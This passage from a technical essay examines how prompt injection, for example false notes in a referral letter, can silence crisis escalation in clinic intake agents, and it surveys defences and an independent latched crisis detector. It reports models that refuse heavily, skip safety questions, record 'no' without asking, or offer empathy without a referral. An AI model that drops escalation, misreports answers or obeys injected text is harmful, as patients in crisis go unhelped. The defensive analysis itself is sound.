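The attacks also differ in how easily a filter on the model's output can catch them. Someone who wants forbidden information has to get the model to write it, which gives the filter something to detect. Silencing an escalation only requires the model to carry on with its ordinary work. If a false note in Dana's record makes the question of her safety look settled, the agent renews her thyroid tablets, and its reply contains nothing harmful for the filter to catch.

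Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model keeps that training wherever it is deployed, but the rule about whom to alert at a particular clinic usually exists only in the operator's system prompt. A model could therefore resist every jailbreak in the test and still drop the escalation rule the first time a document contradicts it. GPT-5.5 refused in 81% of the indirect-attack cases run by Lee, Jang and Choi. Refusal may be the safe outcome for a question about a drug, but it leaves a patient in crisis without help.

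Testers could measure the effect of injected text directly with a simple design, giving an agent the same crisis conversations with and without it and counting how often the alarm reaches a person. Neither Lee and colleagues, nor Lee, Jang and Choi, nor Stamatis and colleagues ran that comparison in their attack tests. No rate from these experiments can substitute for it, so a builder has to run it on the agent in question.

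### What attacks add to the miss rate

An attack rate also has to be combined with two other quantities before it shows how many patients a clinic would miss. Let *q* be the share of crisis sessions in which an attack is present, *a* the miss rate in those sessions, and *b* the miss rate in all the others. The overall end-to-end miss rate *m* is then

*m* = (1 − *q*) × *b* + *q* × *a*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misses 10% of crises without an attack and 90% with one, and that 1% of crisis sessions contain an attack. The overall miss rate is 9.9% plus 0.9%, or 10.8%. A perfect defence against injection would reduce it to 10%, while halving the ordinary failures would reduce it to just under 6%. In this example, attacks cause more misses than ordinary failures only if they occur in more than a tenth of crisis sessions.

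A poisoned policy document that every session retrieves can raise *q* from 1% to 100% at once, which raises the miss rate to 90%. Attacks through shared documents are therefore more concerning than attacks typed by individual patients, even if both succeed equally often. Published tests give some idea of *b*, but most cover consumer chatbots rather than intake agents, and they stop well short of testing the whole crisis path.

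### A crisis banner that normal test results switched off

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) sent it 960 messages based on 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They also examined a banner meant to direct people with suicidal thoughts to 988, the US crisis line.

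One case described a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought of a method, and was seeking help. The researchers wrote 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, reassurance from friends or family, and obstacles to getting care. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results.

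The test results had no bearing on the danger, and no one had planted them to deceive the system, so this is guardrail suppression without an attacker. An intake agent could easily reproduce these conditions, because many agents fetch a patient's recent results automatically. Dana's thyroid tests would probably be in the model's context before she typed anything.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven suicide-related scenarios, each with and without such findings. Only 4 of the 14 cases triggered the banner, and the other ten never did in 160 responses. Three of the scenarios involved active suicidal thoughts and a method the patient had identified, and only one of their six cases triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method. These results show that the banner's activation did not follow clinical risk, but seven scenarios are too few to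 establish that it worked worse as the danger rose.

ChatGPT Health's written answers were better than its use of the banner. In the case of the 27-year-old, all 32 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one of two levels of urgency that the study's physicians had accepted as appropriate. But the banner, a separate layer that offered immediate contact with a human, did not appear. A clinic that reviewed only the text of its agent's replies would not notice the equivalent fault.

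OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and gave a misleading picture of the chatbot's real-world performance.

This objection has some force for the study's best-known number. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health sent patients to too low a level of care in 52% of emergency responses. That figure rests on four cases and two diagnoses, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned an asthma attack. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the same four cases through six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The error rate was 17% with the original exam-style form, 50% when the models answered a patient's message in free text, and 21% when they answered that message with a single letter. Every free-text "error"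 was advice to be seen the same day, and the scale had no separate category for that advice.

The objection is weaker for the banner, because checking whether it appeared did not require anyone to classify prose. The exam-style form cannot be the whole explanation either, since the banner appeared 16 times out of 16 with nearly the same form. Still, the researchers used only single messages and tested the product two to four days after its launch, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since.

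Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that the answer format can change whether a model recommends emergency care, which matters more to intake agents than to chatbots. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, they asked models to answer either in their own words or by choosing one of four letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 letter answers. GPT-5.2 did so in 25 free-text answers and 4 letter answers. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats. On the original study's cases, letter answers scored better than free text, so neither format is safer in general.

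An intake agent produces both formats, writing prose for the patient and a code or tool call for the software. Only the code or tool call starts the crisis path. If the asthma result also holds for psychiatric emergencies, an agent could tell Dana that she needs help tonight and, in the same turn, file her session as routine. Testers therefore have to check the code or tool call itself, in the exact format that the live system uses.

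### Distress recognised, help not offered

The banner study covers one product at one moment. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, tested a wider range of models in its October 2026 DistressBench study. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google failed to refer the user to help such as a suicide hotline in about 35% of test conversations, although they had correctly identified the distress. The article's headline applies the 35% to chatbots rather than conversations, which is a different claim. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, also reported that models recognized distress well but often failed to refer users to help.

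On the crisis path, the detect link worked but the decide link failed, much as with GPT-4o in Shi and colleagues' interviews. DistressBench suggests that much newer models still have this weakness. Voss reports that the failure was most pronounced in multi-turn conversations, where the models offered empathy instead of a referral. A sympathetic reply can make a transcript look safe to a hurried reviewer, even though nothing has been done to connect the patient with a person.

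The 35% is not a suitable value for *b* in the formula above because it averages over models from three companies and counts failures to give a hotline number, not failures to raise an alarm. An intake agent with a clear escalation rule might do better than a general chatbot without one, but it might also do worse because it has another task to complete, such as a refill request.

How well models respond to a crisis depends a good deal on how plainly the patient speaks. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, dating from May 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic helped to make the simulated users more realistic by providing anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental-health support. Transluce reported in August 2026 that newer models respond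 significantly better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with role-play and creative writing about suicide.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by Mpathic, a Seattle company, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six major models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers, but they had difficulty when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly, even without a fictional frame.

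*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in single messages. Five models answered 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets, three times each, and another model rated the answers on a scale that psychologists had helped to design. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 very rarely gave harmful answers, while the other three did so markedly more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies. Some of the ambiguity came from the test, because the models saw each message without earlier conversation. A clinician would also struggle with a single line out of context, but could ask about it.

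Dana's remark about not seeing the point of carrying on is this sort of signal. A builder who tests an agent with patients who say outright that they are suicidal will therefore see better results than the agent would get with the clinic's real patients.

Crisis responses are also often incomplete. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, a blinded benchmark of three chatbots, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. The chatbots rarely made gross errors of urgency. ChatGPT placed the patient at a severely inadequate level of care in 2 of 90 responses, Gemini in 4 and Doubao in 7. A response that omits one item counts as incomplete but may still serve the patient well. However, an alarm that lacks the patient's location or phone number may be useless to the person who receives it.

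### Withdrawal as disclosures accumulate

A model can also weaken the crisis path by failing to stay engaged with the subject. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one after another, such as hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression or an earlier suicide attempt. The therapists put each disclosure into their own words and marked whether the model's reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, gave a specific resource, and invited the client to keep talking about it.

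Nearly all of the 829 replies were empathetic, and nearly all encouraged the client to reach out to someone. But only 41% named a specific resource, and 14% invited the client to continue talking. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a client whose seventh disclosure concerned past self-harm had a 0.8% chance of receiving one, about a sixth of the chance at the first turn.

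Not asking about suicide runs against clinical practice. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking about it in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and that interventions that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. Someone who has just disclosed an earlier attempt may take the lack of further questions as a sign to stop talking about it.

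The model did become more likely to acknowledge the risk as conversations went on, with the odds rising by 62% roughly every two turns. But acknowledgement varied widely by subject. At the first turn, the model acknowledged the risk in an estimated 85% of replies to a disclosure of past self-harm, but in only 27% of replies to a disclosure of past suicidal thoughts. An intake agent with the same tendency would be weakest at acknowledging suicidal thoughts, the subject that the last question of the PHQ-9 is meant to raise.

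Every turn in the study added one more risk factor, so the disclosed risk rose with the length of the conversation. Without comparison conversations about, for example, a sore knee, the study can't show whether the model stopped inviting further talk because of the suicide risk or does so as any conversation gets longer. The researchers also tested only one model, comparable to GPT-4o mini on academic benchmarks, and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure. The rates may be quite different for the models that clinics now use.

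Either cause would be harmful in an intake agent, even if the detector runs separately from the interviewing model. If the model stops asking questions after the third disclosure, the patient may never make the fourth, and the detector will have nothing to flag.

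## Limiting what injected text can do to the agent

Defences against injection aim to reduce the share of crisis sessions that contain an attack and the miss rate in those sessions, which are two terms in the formula for the overall miss rate. Most do little about failures that occur without an attack. They are still worth building, because one poisoned policy document can reach every session and because the same agent can renew prescriptions and open records. No single defence covers all of this, so builders combine several, starting with the model and then moving to the software around it.

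### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text. OpenAI's order puts the system message first, then the developer's message, the user's, and the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only when it is compatible with everything above it. Under this order, Dana can ask the agent to use Spanish, but a line in her old hospital's letter can't cancel the allergy question.

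*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to do this more reliably. Each exercise contains a high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. An attacking model fills the slot, tries its message on the model in training and revises it after each failure. A short program then checks whether the final answer follows the rule. Some exercises make harmless requests look forbidden, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

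Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training slightly reduced the model's win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, so the training carried over to rules that require some judgement. None of these tests measured whether a model raised an alarm.

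A clinic usually can't retrain a commercial model, so it gets this defence by choosing a model with such training and putting the crisis rule in the highest-ranking position the clinic controls.

Ranking can still fail in several ways. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used models' written reasoning to locate the failures. Sometimes a model misses the higher-ranking instruction, sometimes it identifies both instructions but follows the wrong one, and sometimes it reasons correctly but gives an answer that contradicts its reasoning. In one test, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing an access code, but its answer contained the code.

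A model is more likely to break a rule the further back in the conversation the rule appears. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it to answer in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange, but never did so after eight. An intake interview can easily have eight exchanges between the escalation rule and the remark that should trigger it.

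A false statement can mislead the model without conflicting with any instruction. If the letter wrongly reports that another service is looking after Dana's mood, the model can rank every instruction correctly and still fail to escalate.

### Marking untrusted text as data

Builders can mark where untrusted text begins and ends, and instruct the model to treat everything between the marks as data. They can also repeat the system prompt after the patient's message. Both measures need only a few extra tokens. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that marks work only if the model follows them, and nobody can guarantee that for a model that wasn't trained on the marking scheme. Repeating the prompt helps modestly but does not address indirect injection.

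Injected text is hard to limit partly because the same text can be data in one task and an instruction in another. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email that asks for a release date. The email is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but a request to act on if the user wants the agent to reply. A referral letter has the same ambiguity, because the agent should use the drug name in it and ignore anything about how to run the interview.

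Sakib and colleagues tested marking and six other existing defences on teams of medical agents. They added a misleading passage to 591 exam questions in eight ways, two of which used orders and six of which used persuasion. The table shows, in per cent, how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice and how accurate the Llama team was without an attack.

| Defence | Qwen team: attack success | Llama team: attack success | Llama team: accuracy, no attack |
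|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 60.9 | 81.4 |
| Marks around the record | 27.8 | 62.0 | 80.2 |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7 | 55.5 | 78.2 |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7 | 61.1 | 78.8 |
| PromptGuard 2, a detector | 18.7 | 36.3 | 81.4 |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 18.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 |
| PromptArmor, which removes injected text | 15.0 | 23.9 | 80.4 |
| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection | – | 54.7 | 61.9 |
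| Sakib and colleagues' own defence | 3.7 | 7.4 | 81.2 |

Marking made no useful difference here. Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success by six points but lowered accuracy by almost 20, a loss that outweighs the benefit for a clinic.

### Screening what goes in

PromptArmor did best among the existing defences, but it works by detecting instructions. In two further benchmarks, it flagged none of the misleading passages, which relied on persuasion and contained no instructions.

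A test in a working application found the same weakness. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) redesigned software that writes hospital reports and compared the old and new versions under attack, using five small models. The new version's input screen compares the meaning of each request with 55 known injection phrases and with normal requests, adds points for suspicious keywords, and rejects any request that scores above a threshold. It rejected no legitimate requests in the accuracy tests, but it rejected only 2 of the 20 attacks placed in clinical text fields, both blunt override commands. Notes that imitated a physician passed. Kearns applied the screen only to the initial request, and recommends screening wherever untrusted text enters a prompt.

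A language model can also do the screening. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's designs, a second copy of the model reads the conversation while the first drafts a reply, and checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. If it finds a conflict, the system discards the draft and starts again with a warning. This adds little delay to normal sessions. Their other design reviews the finished draft, which takes longer but can also catch cases where the model reasons correctly but writes the wrong reply. With GPT-5.3, these monitors removed up to 86% of rule violations under fixed attacks, but only 45% when the attacks adapted.

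In patient intake, an input screen that leaves flagged messages unanswered could discard a patient's disclosure. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel, as Sakib and colleagues used them, treat flagged records this way. A frightened patient who begs the agent to keep no record can look much like an attacker, so a rejected message still has to reach the component that detects crises.

### Checking what comes out

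*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) reviews the model's answer before the patient sees it. A small model first sorts the question by risk and asks about missing facts, such as pregnancy or the severity of symptoms. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under instructions suited to that risk. Two small models score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for invented or illogical claims. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it rewrites the answer up to three times, and if that fails, it refuses and advises the patient to see a professional.

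On 466 adversarial patient questions, the sorting step reduced unsafe answers from 19.7% to 2.8%. Across three benchmarks, the full system produced acceptable answers 98.7% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 60% to 86.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. The benchmark results probably overstate the system's performance, because "acceptable" means a low score on the same two scales the system uses to decide whether to release an answer. The reviewer for invented claims is also only moderately good. Given one true and one invented answer, it would rate the invented one as riskier about 77% of the time.

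The process takes 13.8 seconds per question on average, which is tolerable in a chat but awkward on a telephone line. The bigger problem for a crisis path is that, like any output filter, it would probably pass a courteous reply to Dana about sleep habits that advises her to see her doctor. The evaluation also lists a warning that the patient must act immediately as an example of unprofessional tone, which makes sense for a question about vitamins but not in an emergency.

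Sakib and colleagues' defence checks the reasons behind a decision. They had noticed that a model often followed a false note in the record, but rejected the same note in 84% to 89% of those cases when asked to compare it with the patient's findings. Their method applies this finding in four steps.

1. After the agents have decided, a small model sorts each sentence of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
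2. A larger model looks for any judgement that supports the decision. If it finds none, the decision stands.
3. If it finds one, it tests every judgement against the findings.
4. The system deletes the judgements that fail, and the agents decide again.

The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records. Attackers who rewrote their text after seeing each answer succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence, compared with 54% to 84% without it. The method also deletes true judgements that the checker can't confirm. On the hardest questions, a true note raised one team's accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence lowered it to 52%.

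In Dana's case, the checker could compare a false verdict of low risk with what she typed tonight and remove it, because the verdict is a judgement. But a false report that she denied any thoughts of self-harm would count as a finding, and the method accepts findings without checking them.

Omissions are hard to detect by reading an answer. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, looked for the missing information in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it runs. They used a separate program, called a verbaliser, to turn the activations into short plain-language descriptions, which they call the model's thoughts. A judge model then checked either the thoughts or the answer for signs of manipulation, without seeing the original document.

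In one attack, text hidden in 50 discharge letters made Gemma-3-27B leave out the diagnoses and write reassuring summaries. The judge caught 49 of the 50 cases when it read the model's thoughts, but only 2 when it read the answers. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the altered summaries. A test on Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results.

Of all these defences, this one comes closest to detecting a suppressed escalation, but it isn't ready for use in crisis escalation. In a different attack, forged turn markers made Gemma recommend a particular drug in all 50 cases, and the judge caught only 7 from the thoughts. Nobody has tested the method against attacks designed to evade it. It requires access to the model's activations, which a clinic doesn't have when it rents a model through a supplier's interface, and the verbaliser has to run for every token of the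 answer. The successful test also involved an order to reassure, which left traces showing that the model's manner was imposed. A false fact that the model simply accepts may leave no such trace.

### Restricting tools and fixing the order of steps

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. Kearns replaced one agent that could use every tool with several specialised agents, each with a short list of permitted tools. Software outside the model blocks all other calls. The redesign stopped seven attacks that aimed to misuse a tool. In six of them the model still attempted the injected call, so the permissions worked even after the attack had succeeded on the model.

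The redesign as a whole reduced the success rate of attacks aimed outside the reporting task, such as leaking data or replacing the report, from 21.7% to 2.5%. Attacks that used clinical text fields to change the reported COVID-19 diagnosis succeeded almost as often as before, in 22 of 30 attempts compared with 23 of 30, because writing a diagnosis is part of the agent's job. Kearns was the only scorer and grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be explained by the scoring and grouping.

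With the extra security, report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. The median time per report increased by 5 to 72 seconds, depending on the model and the type of report.

Goh and colleagues add human approval for actions with serious consequences. In their example, a discharge assistant prepares medication changes and waits for a clinician to approve them.

A builder can also fix the sequence of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. Kearns describes CaMeL, a design that derives the steps from the trusted user's request alone. Retrieved text can supply values for those steps but can't change them. CaMeL solved most tasks in a standard test of agents, though the design makes an agent somewhat less useful. In an intake agent, the clinic would have to write the sequence, since the patient can't be the trusted party. A refill interview suits this approach because its steps hardly vary.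 Ordinary code can ask about allergies and safety in every session, whatever the hospital's letter contains. The drawback is a stiffer interview, because the agent has less freedom to pursue an unexpected answer.

### Stored notes and server configuration

An agent's notes are no more trustworthy than the documents they may have come from. In Mindgard's test of Doctronic, a tripled dose appeared in the note forwarded to a doctor. If software places such a note in the system prompt of a later chat, the false dose gets the highest rank in the hierarchy. Builders can keep notes out of the system prompt, store the origin and date of each entry, and save the patient's exact words instead of a paraphrase. Goh and colleagues also recommend separate memory for each authenticated user.

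Kearns removed conversational memory, so each agent handles one call and keeps nothing. The original application used a single conversation for all requests, which allowed one user's injection to retrieve another patient's report. Removing memory seriously limits an intake agent, because it can't connect tonight's remark with one from last week.

Keeping configuration on the server is simpler. In Kearns's original application, a logged-in user could edit the prompt material as it left the browser, and 59% of attacks by this route succeeded. The new version builds the prompt on the server and ignores the browser's copy, which removes this route. The chatbot that Madrid-García and Rujas examined needed the same fix because it sent its system prompt from the browser. The change requires little more than programming time, but it does not stop injection by someone who can write in a clinical text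 field.

### The defences in a refill agent

Suppose the letter from Dana's old hospital contains hostile text meant to make the refill agent approve a controlled painkiller, reveal another patient's record, put a false thyroid dose in the clinician's summary, and drop the question of Dana's safety. The table shows what each defence would remove and what could still go wrong.

| Defence | Harm it removes | Harm that remains |
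|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | Obedience to most plain orders in the letter | The model accepts a false statement as fact |
| Marking text as data | Little on its own | The model ignores the marks |
| Input screening | Blunt override commands | Text in a clinician's voice passes |
| Output checks | Some judgements that the findings contradict | A polite reply without an alarm passes |
| Limited tools | The painkiller and the other patient's record | The agent does its permitted work and alerts nobody |
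| Fixed steps | The missing safety question | The model misjudges Dana's answer |
| Untrusted notes | The letter's influence on later system prompts | The letter still misleads tonight's session |
| Server configuration | Edits to the escalation rule in the browser | The model doesn't follow the rule |

Correcting the false dose requires one more measure. Kearns proposes, but has not tested, having ordinary software write values from reliable tools into a report after the model finishes. At Dana's clinic, the software would replace any dose the model took from the letter with the one in the prescription database. It could copy her questionnaire answers into the report in the same way.

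### Forbidden actions and omissions

Permissions can block a forbidden action because the agent has to request it. When the agent requests a controlled painkiller, the software can check the request against a list and refuse it. But when an escalation is suppressed, there is no request to check. The agent renews a permitted drug at the right dose for the right patient and then calls Complete, which is also permitted, so every permission check passes even though nobody contacts Dana.

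Human approval has the same gap. A clinician can reject a proposed change to a prescription, but when the agent does nothing about a disclosure, the clinician has no proposal to review.

Utah's agreement with Legion Health contains both kinds of rule. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reported that the parties signed it in mid-March. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI cannot issue new prescriptions, change doses, or prescribe controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Ordinary software can enforce these limits without understanding what the patient writes. The AI must also escalate immediately "if it detects suicidality". Permissions cannot enforce that duty, because it applies only once the AI has detected suicidality.

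A builder can prevent part of the omission by having the software refuse every renewal until the session contains an answer to the safety question. That answer could still be false. If the model fills in the form, it can write "no" without having asked, as GPT-4o did for topics that its psychiatric interviews had not covered.

### Relying on a stronger model

Recent models resist most attacks, so a clinic could reasonably ask whether a better model would make most of this work unnecessary. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful aims. All three resisted most of them, and attacks that disguised the text in a fixed way almost never worked. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray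 Swan.

The best argument for a stronger model is that it could reduce omissions, which permissions cannot do. A model that is better at interpreting indirect language should recognise more remarks like Dana's, with or without an attack. Ordinary failures probably cause most missed crises, so this could prevent more of them than any defence in the table. A clinic should therefore use the strongest model it can afford.

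Relying on that model alone is riskier, because resistance to injection depends on the setting and on how often an attacker can try. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, released in February. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

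None of these percentages applies directly, because Opus 4.6 is ten months old and an intake agent is neither a coding tool nor a graphical interface. But even with Opus 4.8 and the Fable models, the attacks that still worked were mainly adaptive, meaning they change after each failure. Anyone who can repeatedly open a clinic's public chat can try such attacks. Tests of this kind also do not measure crisis escalation.

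False information can still mislead a more capable agent. If the letter reports in ordinary clinical language that another service is already looking after Dana, even a careful nurse might believe it. The nurse could ring the other service to check, but the agent could do so only if the clinic had given it a way to and it decided that the letter needed checking.

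## Building a crisis path the language model cannot switch off

Permissions and output filters can't make an agent raise an alarm when it fails to do so, so something other than the agent has to watch for a crisis. Better training reduces these failures but doesn't eliminate them. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on simulated psychiatric interviews, then tested it with 256 simulated patients designed to provoke mistakes. The model underestimated an acute safety risk in 12.9% of these cases, compared with 30.5% before the training. Real patients are usually less difficult, so these figures don't estimate error rates in a clinic. But the remaining failures included not escalating care, and Schmidgall and colleagues want external safeguards before any trial with real patients.

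One such safeguard is a parallel path, a second route from the patient's words to a human that keeps working whatever the agent does.

### Control and protection in industrial plants

Chemical plants have used this arrangement for a long time. A control system keeps temperature and pressure at the levels required for production, and a protection system has sensors, logic and valves that detect dangerous conditions and bring the plant to a safe state. HSE's *Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, explains that engineers normally design the control system for flexible operation and high output rather than to prevent accidents, although its failure often leads to them.

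An intake agent resembles the control system in that it is flexible and is meant to get interviews and refills done. Tool-call escalation, in which the model must decide to raise the alarm, makes the same agent responsible for protection as well.

In its guidance on control systems, HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system. If the two share a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance team, the operator should define how they stay independent. *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996), a guide from the US nuclear regulator, NRC, summarises a similar rule for reactors. If a component shared by control and protection fails, the remaining equipment must still meet all the requirements for a protection system. When an intake agent relies on tool calls to escalate a crisis, the language model is the shared component, and no protection remains if it fails.

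### The design in pseudocode

The pseudocode below would run on the server behind Dana's refill chat. The server calls the agent and the detector as separate programs. The three-second limit is a placeholder.

```
on patient_message(patient, raw_text):
    save(patient, raw_text)
    result = detector.check(patient, time_limit = 3 s)

    if result == "possible crisis":
        raise_alarm(patient)
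    else if result != "no sign found":      # timeout, error, garbled output
        hold_for_review(patient)

    if not alarm_on(patient) and not on_hold(patient):
        draft = agent.reply(patient, raw_text)   # agent may call raise_alarm

    if alarm_on(patient):       send(APPROVED_CRISIS_TEXT)
    else if on_hold(patient):   send(APPROVED_HOLDING_TEXT)
    else:                       send(draft)

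on screening_answer(patient, question, answer):
    if answer in ALARM_ANSWERS[question]:
        raise_alarm(patient)

raise_alarm(patient):           # detector, rules, agent and staff
    alarm_on(patient) = true
    notify(person_on_duty)

clear_alarm(patient, person):   # staff login only
    if authorised(person):
        alarm_on(patient) = false
```

The server saves Dana's message and passes it to the detector before the agent receives it, so the detector gets her original words, not a translation or summary. HSE recommends measuring as directly as possible, and gives the example of a gauge that infers a liquid's level from back pressure and is wrong when the liquid's density changes. An agent's summary is also an indirect measurement. Psychiatrists who read the transcripts in Schmidgall and colleagues' study found invented details, or symptoms the patient had never discussed, in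 5 of 60 encounters with the untrained model and 1 of 60 with the trained one.

The detector runs as its own process with its own credentials. The agent's account can't stop the detector, change its settings or access its queue, so an injection that takes over the agent can't either.

Cerebral, a US telehealth company, ran a detector of this kind in 2022. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a script that fetched patients' latest chat messages every ten minutes and posted possible crises to a channel that crisis specialists watched. The median delay between message and post was 8 to 11 minutes, depending on the day. That delay was reasonable for patients writing to their care team, but Dana may close the chat within two minutes, so her clinic's server should call the detector for every message.

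### One-way authority and the latch

The detector, the screening rules, the agent and the staff can all raise an alarm, but only an authorised member of staff can downgrade or cancel one. The database enforces this by giving the agent's account permission to add alarms but not to change or delete them.

The agent should still be able to raise alarms, because it sometimes catches signs of risk that a detector misses. Stamatis and colleagues describe how Ash, the mental-health chatbot, uses both. A classifier reads users' messages without access to the chat model's outputs or internal state, and it alone controls a banner with crisis resources. In a sample of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The chat model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code for such thoughts,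 and only the chat model recognised it later. The clinicians mainly reviewed conversations that another AI system had flagged, so the classifier may have missed more than 80.

One-way authority is easy to lose inside the detector itself. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes a system with a fast classifier that flags messages and a language model, the pass-gate, that confirms or dismisses each flag. Ash's classifier also has a second stage that verifies flags. This second check spares staff many false alarms over figures of speech, but it lets a language model cancel a warning. A clinic can keep the second stage and restrict it to setting priorities, so that a person still sees every flag but reviews a doubtful one the same night instead of calling within minutes.

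An alarm must also latch, which means it stays on until an authorised person clears it. HSE advises that trips, the automatic shutdowns in a plant, should not reset themselves without adequate justification. At Dana's clinic, the latched alarm is attached to her record on the server, so she can't clear it by closing the browser, starting a new chat or writing that she was joking. Doctronic's chatbot had no such latch when Mindgard tested it.

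Ash uses a time limit instead. After the classifier confirms a risk, Ash monitors the chat model's output more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. Nobody at a clinic has to clear that state, which makes sense for an app without clinical staff on call. In an intake agent, a time limit would let the patient, or someone else holding the phone, wait until the closer monitoring ended.

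While the latch is on, the server sends text that clinicians approved and doesn't call the agent for a reply. The model therefore can't soften the message, leave out the crisis line or change the subject. Dana can keep writing, and the server stores her messages for the person who will contact her.

### Screening answers that trigger by rule

Some disclosures need no interpretation because the patient chooses from fixed answers. The last item of the PHQ-9 has four, from "not at all" to "nearly every day". The Columbia screener is a short series of yes-or-no questions about suicidal thoughts, intent, plans and behaviour. The clinic's software can show these questions with buttons and compare each answer with a list. If the list contains every answer to the PHQ-9 item except "not at all", a click on "several days" raises the alarm. For the Columbia screener, the clinic's clinicians decide which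 answers require immediate contact and which require a review the same day.

The software has to ask the questions itself, because agents skip them. Schmidgall and colleagues' model omitted at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated intakes, even after training. The software also has to record each answer from the patient's own click, or a key press on a telephone line, and never from the agent's account.

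*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) shows why the source of the answer matters. Two clinicians in training settled on four rules for chatbot replies, such as that a reply to someone in crisis must include a recognised crisis resource. The team used a solver, a program for checking logic, to prove that the rules were consistent. Ordinary code then applied the rules to 16 facts about each exchange, so the same facts always led to the same verdict. But a language model supplied 15 of the 16 facts, so a misread message could still produce the wrong verdict. For the few questions that a button can answer, no model has to interpret a message.

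A patient can still click "not at all" when it isn't true, so a reassuring answer never lowers an alarm that something else has raised. An unanswered question doesn't count as a "no", and the software does not close the session normally until the patient has answered or the session has gone to staff for review.

### Timeouts, errors and the cost of caution

Many industrial plants transmit a sensor's reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, a method that HSE lists among its fail-safe principles. The lowest valid reading is 4 milliamps, so a current of zero means a wire has broken. The pseudocode likewise lets the agent reply only after the detector has returned "no sign found". Any other result, or no result, puts the session on hold.

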